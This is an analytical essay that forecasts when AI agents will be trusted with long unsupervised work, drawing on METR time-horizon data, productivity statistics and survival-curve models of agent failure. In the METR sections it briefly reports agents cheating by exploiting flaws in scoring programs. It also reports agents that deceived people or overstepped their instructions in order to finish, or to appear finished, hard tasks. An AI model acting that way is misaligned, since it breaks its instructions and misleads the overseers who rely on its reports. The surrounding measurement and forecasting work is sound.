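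Firms show the same pattern. A Census Bureau working paper found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Two-thirds of those firms mainly used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, a survey by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), executives believed that AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains. In November, executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies had given their workers AI tools but hadn't yet worked out what to do next, which resembles the stage when factories had bought electric motors but kept their old shafts.

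These surveys mostly cover chatbots and assistants, and the evidence about agents is thinner and more mixed. Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, reports that agents booked 500 food deliveries and four rides out of 320 million Uber trips in the week of Halloween, or fewer than two in a million. Ordering a car already takes only a few taps, so an agent adds little. By contrast, Meta's agent, Muse, gained 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks, roughly 3% of the two countries' adults. But signing up for an agent is a much smaller step than letting it do a day's work unsupervised. Olson also cites a Gartner review that found that fewer than a tenth of companies' agent deployments were producing a "robust" return.

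### Investment and productivity

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that investment in American data centres and their equipment will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took during their booms. But data centres correspond to the power stations of the 1880s. Building them shows that suppliers expect demand, but it doesn't show that customers have changed how they work.

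*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much this spending has raised American GDP so far. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to American GDP. The build-out had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the stock market boom. These estimates cover only the effects of extra demand. Furman believes that AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out.

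The official productivity figures look better than that at first, but the strongest of them covers a single quarter, which is unreliable. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics had put the same figure at 3.6% a month earlier. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%, revised from the 2.1% in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

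Economists disagree about how much of the recent pickup in productivity growth to credit to AI. Brynjolfsson thinks that the American economy has reached the rising part of the J-curve, which he calls the "harvest phase" (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Carollo and colleagues think that the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Workers' own reports imply that AI saves 2.1% of all working hours. If workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, AI would, by a rough calculation, have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release. The true contribution is probably smaller, because workers surely don't use all of that time productively and may overestimate how much they save. The evidence so far seems to favor Carollo and colleagues' view, although a J-curve would look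 much the same at this stage.

### What the class predicts for each date

These histories mostly record when a technology changed the whole economy, while the main question about agents is when somebody will first let them do long tasks unsupervised. These two events can be decades apart. Electricity companies had paying customers within about two years of the light bulb, long before electricity raised productivity. The same lag would put the first paid, unsupervised use of agents in 2026, but this comparison is weak evidence because unsupervised agents require users to trust their judgement, which electric motors did not.

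The class has more to offer on later dates. With the Devin demonstration of March 2024 as the start, it gives the following range:

| Milestone | Precedent | Lag | Same lag for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | IBM's personal computer, 1981 to 1984 | At most 3 years | 2027 |
| Wide use | Electric motors in factories, 1881 to about 1903 | 22 years | 2046 |
| Higher productivity across the economy | Personal computer, 1981 to about 1995 | 14 years | 2038 |
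| Higher productivity across the economy | Electricity, 1881 to the early 1920s | About 40 years | About 2064 |

A forecaster who counted from the first commercial computers in 1951 would get 2068 in the third row instead of 2038. The 2027 date is too early for unsupervised work, since the people who used the computers it is based on sat in front of them all day. The dates based on electricity are probably too late, because technologies have spread faster over time. On this evidence, a date in the 2030s seems most reasonable for wide use. Productivity gains large enough to be obvious in national statistics would probably follow in the late 2030s or the 2040s. If drop-in agents need little reorganisation, both could come years earlier.

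## The case for extrapolating the agents' own record

Electric motors and robotaxis can only suggest how long people take to trust an unfamiliar machine. Forecasters can now extrapolate from the agents' own record without first choosing another technology to compare agents to. METR has results for models released since 2019, and the length of task those models can complete has grown exponentially over the whole period.

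Forecasters can also test predictions made this way sooner. A forecast of next year's time horizon can look wrong within months, while nobody can test a date based on the history of self-driving cars until the 2030s. But extending a trend line isn't reference-class forecasting, so it needs its own track record. Kokotajlo lists it among the methods that people mislabel as the outside view.

### How METR measures a time horizon

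METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, which a few very slow people affect less than they would an ordinary average.

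Each agent then tried each task about eight times (METR now uses six runs), and METR counted every run as a success or a failure. It fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task whose length equals its horizon.

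An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% time horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at the model's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were therefore partly predictable, which would help a firm decide which jobs to keep for people.

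Some agents cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and correct the scores.

### The trend and the latest models

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

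In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, and for models released since 2024 it was 89 days. The choice of tasks explains part of the change, because the new suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

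| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

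The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others come from the January update. The 2025 figures may be slightly high, because in March METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%.

The intervals widen because the suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. It issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

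METR replaced the suite in November, adding far longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The models did much worse at tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

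### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Car companies and robot analysts forecast too much too soon. People who extrapolated time horizons have so far made the opposite mistake.

The cleanest test starts with Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. If horizons double every 131 days, the best model a year later should reach

5 hours × 2^(365/131) ≈ 34 hours.

The seven-month trend gives 18 hours and the 89-day trend gives 86 hours. The reported figure, about a working week, is closest to the middle forecast. The comparison is rough because the November result comes from a different set of tasks, but the original seven-month trend was clearly too slow.

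Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed too low even with the trend available. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the next month, and by March Cotra had called the forecasts "much too conservative". The November figure is near the top of the predicted range.

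One forecast of a slowdown has yet to be resolved. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning can't keep expanding at the same rate once it uses a large share of a company's computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

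A reader of the essay noticed that the horizon at 80% success, which is more relevant to trust, seemed to have returned to its older, slower growth after o3, even while the 50% horizon rose sharply. METR has found the two trends very similar overall, and some of its staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

This record is good, but it covers less than two years and essentially one benchmark, and every forecast in it concerns what agents can do in a test. Nobody has yet built a comparable record of forecasting when people will use agents' work without checking it.

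### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced a second measure, the Remote Labor Index, which is closer to that question. It tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%.

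Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, and the previous version of Fable 17.9%. A single update more than doubled Fable's score, so a low score today is weak evidence of a low score next year.

GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long tasks in METR's tests, but it matched the professional on only about one freelance project in five. Even with Fable 5.2, a client would get inferior work on almost six projects in ten, and would have to check all ten to find out which. Success rates have risen very fast from a very low base, but most of the improvement needed for dependable work is still to come.

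### What users let agents do

Usage data show how much of this ability people use. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, roughly doubling in about four months, which is close to the pace of time horizons. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users were coming to trust the models they already had and attempting more ambitious work with them. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was because many new users arrived and the holidays ended, leaving people less time for hobby projects. A few months of growth followed by a dip is too short a record to extrapolate from.

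Anthropic's staff are experienced users of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the number of times they stepped in fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3.

Among business customers, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the agents' actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. It may be lower for complex tasks because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, and because the people who set such tasks are probably more experienced. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions reduce the need for supervision only if they come at the right moments, and Anthropic doesn't know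 whether they do.

Anthropic concludes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It points out that METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, while even the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The horizon is measured in human working time, and agents work several times faster than people, so a 42-minute turn may contain a few hours of human work. METR's tests also have no user who might interrupt.

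Vendors are meanwhile reducing the interruptions in their own products. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that Claude Code's default approval steps prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode lets such tasks run with fewer interruptions. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting that in its own tests Fable 5.2 had run loosely defined engineering work for days, sometimes coordinating more than a thousand other agents. However, the company has not published newer figures on how long customers let agents run.

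Consumers have signed up quickly for agents such as Meta's Muse, but the few Uber bookings suggest they have been slow to delegate tasks to the agents.

### Tidy tests and untidy work

The best-supported objection is that METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score them. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness makes agents reach a given level of performance later but doesn't slow their improvement.

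Automatic scoring also overstates how well agents perform. METR reports that their performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of by tests alone. A new feature can pass every test and still be unusable, for instance because it duplicates existing code or because the next programmer can't follow it. Someone has to find and fix such problems, so a customer who relied on test results alone would remove the human check too early.

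Real work also depends on knowing the project. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer a 40-hour week might therefore take an insider between

40 ÷ 18 ≈ 2 hours and 40 ÷ 5 = 8 hours.

Data from inside OpenAI fit this well. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If OpenAI timed those tasks by how long its own researchers need, a horizon of a week in a newcomer's working time and one of about three hours in an insider's could describe the same ability. Success also varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving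 inference (running a finished model). Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That can be true of selected tasks even though agents fail at more than half of ordinary shorter ones.

The gap looks larger at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared models' horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons their benchmark scores would predict. The predictions were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Naam's figures imply actual horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

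Critics replied to Naam that some real tasks are impossible. If one request in five rests on a mistaken idea or on data that doesn't exist, no agent can reach 80% success on tasks of any length, however capable it becomes. Impossible tasks affect 50% horizons less, and at that threshold METR's horizon of a working week is still 10 to 20 times OpenAI's two to four hours. The objection explains less well Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, real work is falling further behind the tests, contrary to what Kwa and colleagues found for messy tasks.

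Which of them is right may depend on how easily someone can check the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, for example by comparing a rebuilt program with the original. They were much weaker where the work required strategic judgement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found an acceleration across several measures since 2024, but warned that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can detect success, so it improves agents most on tasks that were already easy to check.

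Finally, people may not let an agent do a task even if it can. METR's report also found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. A manager who knows this has a reason to keep checking even as the success rate rises. The usage data partly weaken this objection, because they show that experienced users stopped approving each step long before agents were dependable, though they may still have reviewed the final work.

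### How much measurement errors matter

Errors in the level of a time horizon have a limited effect on forecast dates, because horizons grow so fast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 131 days, an error of that size moves a forecast date by about five months, and a tenfold error moves it by 14 months.

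An error in the growth rate matters far more. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably makes the doubling time measured since 2023 too short. This effect can't explain the growth from five hours to a working week over the past year.

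Growth could also speed up if agents help to build their successors. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't assess these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

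### The date for agents

The event to forecast is the first paid use of agents for a full day's work that nobody watches or fully checks. That requires at least an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. The best agents have probably reached this on METR's tasks, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours. If Naam's figure of 12 minutes for OpenAI is right, the horizon on real work must still grow 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings, to reach eight hours.

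| What agents must achieve | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours at 80% success on METR's tasks | Late 2026 | Late 2026 |
| 8 hours at 80% success on real work | Summer 2028 | Late 2029 |
| The same, plus a tenfold margin for higher reliability | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |

The tenfold margin is a placeholder, because nobody has measured horizons at 99% success. The date in the first row is too early because it ignores the difference between tests and real work. The other two rows place the event between 2028 and 2031, at least for programming and other work that is easy to check. The most favourable comparison with self-driving cars suggests 2032, up to four years later.

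These dates assume that customers stop checking agents' work soon after agents become reliable enough, and that success on real work grows as fast as success on tests. Naam's four months of data are the main evidence against the second assumption. If the real-work horizon doubles only once a year, agents will reach the second row's standard in early 2032, the same date as the comparison with cars gives.

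## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

METR's 50% horizon measures how long a task an agent can complete half the time, but a firm that wants to run an agent unsupervised needs to know how long a task it can complete almost every time. In January, METR (2026) warned that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate tasks of that length. Some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time, because mistakes would be costly and hard to spot.

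To convert the task length an agent can handle at one success rate into the length at another, a forecaster has to assume a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. Forecasters use three curves, which give nearly the same length around 50% success, where METR has plenty of data. At 99%, the lengths can differ by more than a factor of ten.

### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest curve. It assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not failed so far is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length *h*, it has a 25% chance at length 2*h*, because it has to get through both halves. In general,

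S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where S(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time *t*. The length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* is therefore *h* × log₂(1/*p*). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth.

This curve fits an agent that has to complete many steps in a row and rarely recovers from a mistake. If such an agent finishes one day's work half the time, it finishes two days' work in a row only a quarter of the time.

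Ord found that the curve fitted METR's data on agents about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It fitted people worse. The professionals METR timed completed about half of the tasks lasting 1.5 hours. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of

2^(−12/1.5) = 2^(−8) ≈ 0.4%.

Their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord gives the predicted rate as 6.25%, an arithmetical slip that makes the discrepancy look smaller than it is.)

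### METR's curve

The curve that METR fits to its results is easiest to compare with Ord's when written with the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. These fall by the same factor every time the task doubles in length:

odds = (*h*/*t*)^*b*, so S(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Statisticians call this the log-logistic curve. Doubling a task's length halves the odds of success when *b* = 1, but multiplies them by 0.57 when *b* = 0.8, so success falls more slowly at the lower value.

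The formula describes how difficulty rises with task length and was not meant to describe when during a task an agent goes wrong. If it is used for that purpose, with *b* at or below 1, it implies that the chance of failing per minute is highest at the start of the task and then falls.

The 80% horizon on this curve is 4^(1/*b*) times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a four- to sixfold gap, which corresponds to a *b* between 1 (fourfold) and about 0.77 (sixfold).

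### Why Ord changed his mind

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which statisticians often use for the lifetimes of patients and machine parts. It adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula:

S(*t*) = exp(−ln 2 × (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's curve. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises during the task, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, perhaps because an agent that has got through the early steps has understood what to do. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people.

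Suppose that a person and two agents all have a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

| | 10-minute tasks | 64-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with constant hazard (*k* = 1) | 99% | 6% |
| Agent with *k* = 0.6 | 96% | 20% |
| Person with *k* = 0.37 | 88% | 31% |

A lower *k* helps on very long tasks and hurts on short ones, so it is neither better nor worse in itself.

These fits persuaded Ord because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. He pointed out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He concluded that agents do better than he had thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. He also noted that *k* had stayed near 0.6 for years while the overall hazard fell. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5. Its long 50% horizon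 and ordinary 80% horizon should mean a low, human-like *k*, but its estimated *k* was similar to other models', and he suspected that noisy data was the reason.

Hamilton's fits don't show whether the Weibull curve is better than METR's, because each curve fitted better for seven models. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but his main conclusion is that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

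### One agent, three answers

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considered reliable on the tasks it used until November. Let *b* be 0.8 and *k* be 0.6. The 99% horizons are

- constant hazard: 16 hours × log₂(1/0.99) = 16 hours × 0.0145 ≈ 14 minutes;
- log-logistic: 16 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.8) ≈ 3 minutes;
- Weibull: 16 hours × 0.0145^(1/0.6) ≈ 50 seconds.

The next table shows how long the 99% horizon would take to reach 16 hours if horizons doubled every 4.3 months, METR's rate for models released since 2023.

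| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 6 | 26 months |
| Log-logistic | 2 hours 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 8 | 36 months |
| Weibull | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 | 44 months |

The time horizons from the log-logistic and Weibull curves differ by less than half an hour at an 80% success rate, so even excellent data at that level would barely distinguish the curves. At 99%, one horizon is almost four times the other. Using Hamilton's fits, Ord estimated a twentyfold gap at that level.

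The value of *b* in the example is only illustrative, but it matters as much as the choice of curve. METR's March figures for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, imply a *b* of about 0.6. With that value, the log-logistic 99% horizon in the example drops from 3 minutes to 25 seconds.

The waits also rest on the assumption that horizons double steadily and the whole curve moves towards longer tasks without changing shape. Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its *k*, which supports the assumption of a constant shape. But *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that compares METR's curves for agents and people, found that the agents' curves had been getting flatter, though the trend was noisy. If the flattening continues, 99% horizons will grow more slowly than 50% horizons and the waits will be longer.

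The essay also argues against using any fixed success rate, because people don't reach 99% on long METR tasks either. On METR's human curve, the success rate is about 22% at 16 hours. The essay proposes measuring the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. For GPT-5 that was 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon, and the measure had been doubling every 1.9 months. This is a fair way to compare abilities, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust an agent. METR regards its human success rates as weak evidence because participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. Participants were also new to each task, whereas an employer would compare an agent with staff who know the job.

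### How much depends on METR's choices

In March 2026 METR published a sensitivity analysis by the statistician Alexander Barry, who tried about a dozen ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of the task suite, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon varied by a factor of two. Compared with METR's standard method, the alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

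Failures on easy tasks can distort the whole curve. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so it can fit an occasional failure there only by becoming flatter everywhere, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

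A possible remedy is to assume that an agent always has some chance of failing, however easy the task. Barry tried a maximum success rate of 99.5%, loosely based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. In the worked example, that would cut the log-logistic 99% horizon from 3 minutes to about 80 seconds. If the maximum were below 99%, the agent would have no 99% horizon, even if it got better at long tasks.

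Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore probably too long on average, which inflates the best models' 50% horizons. To estimate by how much, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to between roughly 7 and 8 hours, depending on the curve, but Barry couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

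Other corrections raise horizons instead. ErnestScribbler found an increase of 28 to 47% from counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when timing tasks. Barry considered task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, since it can change a horizon by about a factor of two in either direction.

No method was clearly best. When Barry hid one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results, a log-logistic curve with the same *b* for every model performed best. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's standard method.

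### Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

Two tasks that each take a person an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Moss (2026) modelled this in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* by giving every task its own difficulty, which depended partly on its length and partly on chance. This gives two ways to define an 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

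The typical and marginal horizons are equal at 50% but differ at 80%, where hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks can raise it, since success on easy tasks is already close to 100%. Moss found that varied difficulty made the 80% horizon about ten times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes. The marginal horizon is the relevant one for a firm that gives an agent whatever work comes in.

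Moss also concluded, on weaker evidence, that METR's published 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task length, so the curve already reflects both easy and hard tasks, and Moss withdrew the statement that METR computes the typical horizon. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably differ because Moss's model treated errors in guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

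If Moss is right, the delay is about a year or two. With steady doubling, agents would reach month-long tasks at 80% success in October 2030 by the marginal definition, instead of February 2029. But Moss also found that steady and accelerating growth fitted the past equally well. With accelerating growth, the marginal date would be January 2029, which cancels the delay.

### What a falling curve cannot show

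Varied difficulty also undermines the evidence that changed Ord's mind. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and the agent never fails them. The other half are hard, and the agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour. The hazard is constant within each group.

| Task length | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
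| 1 hour | 100% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 25% | 62.5% | 17% |
| 3 hours | 100% | 12.5% | 56.3% | 10% |

The agent does not become more dependable as any task in the example goes on, although the last two columns alone would suggest that it does. The apparent hazard falls because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, so the remaining successes are mostly on easy ones.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this ambiguity is general. Any log-logistic curve with *b* at or below 1 can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, but it can also come from tasks in which the hazard rises. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a perfectly measured curve is compatible with both. Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would make a constant hazard look like a falling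 one. Hamilton's fits therefore describe the overall curve correctly but don't show that agents become less likely to fail partway through a job.

The difference affects how firms should use agents. If the hazard really fell within each task, a firm could supervise the agent for the first hour and then leave it to work alone. In the mixed example, supervising the first hour helps only by revealing which tasks are hard. If the hazard rises, a firm should break long jobs into shorter ones and check each result before starting the next.

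### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs provide information that the curve does not. In the example, an agent that attempts a one-hour task twice has a 100% chance of succeeding both times if the task is easy and a 25% chance if it is hard, or 62.5% on average. Its chance of completing a two-hour task once is also 62.5%, because with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run, whatever the mixture of difficulties.

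If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run. If it falls, they are riskier. Zhao turns this comparison into a formula:

chance of two successes at length *t* = chance of one success at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*,

where *k* now describes the hazard within a task. For *k* = 1 the matching single task is twice as long. For *k* = 2, a rising hazard, it is 1.4 times as long, and for *k* = 0.5 it is four times as long.

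METR runs each task several times, and the results show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how likely an agent is to succeed at them. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If length alone determined the chance of success, this would happen in only about 60% of cases.

Zhao applied the formula to METR's data and found no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. For the strongest models, the results pointed towards rising hazards. In METR's original data, this held for all five of those models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid errors that affect a whole batch. In the newer data, it held for nine of ten under the main method, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed and timed. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper that independently found rising hazards in the same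 data.

These results depend on several assumptions. Runs of the same task must fail independently, and the mixture of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. The most doubtful assumption is that the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be if they made up a complete short task. If they are harder, long tasks could look disproportionately risky even if the hazard doesn't rise during the task. METR records only whether an agent completed each task, and Zhao proved that it is generally impossible to tell from such records whether this assumption fails.

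### Four experiments on the opening steps

Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous answer by one listed number and adds another. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain, and a program could check every answer. Each of the four experiments used 100 new chains, with eight runs at each length. Zhao published the main tests in advance.

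The assumption failed in all four experiments. In the first, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. The drop was 13 to 14 points in the second experiment, depending on the model's settings, and 9.5 points in the third. The fourth experiment used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps.

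Much of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, doubling the length of the lists reduced accuracy even when the model had to compute only the first 24 steps, although the change added just 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read). Asking for more steps with the lists unchanged made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half the drop, and asking for more steps also clearly reduced accuracy.

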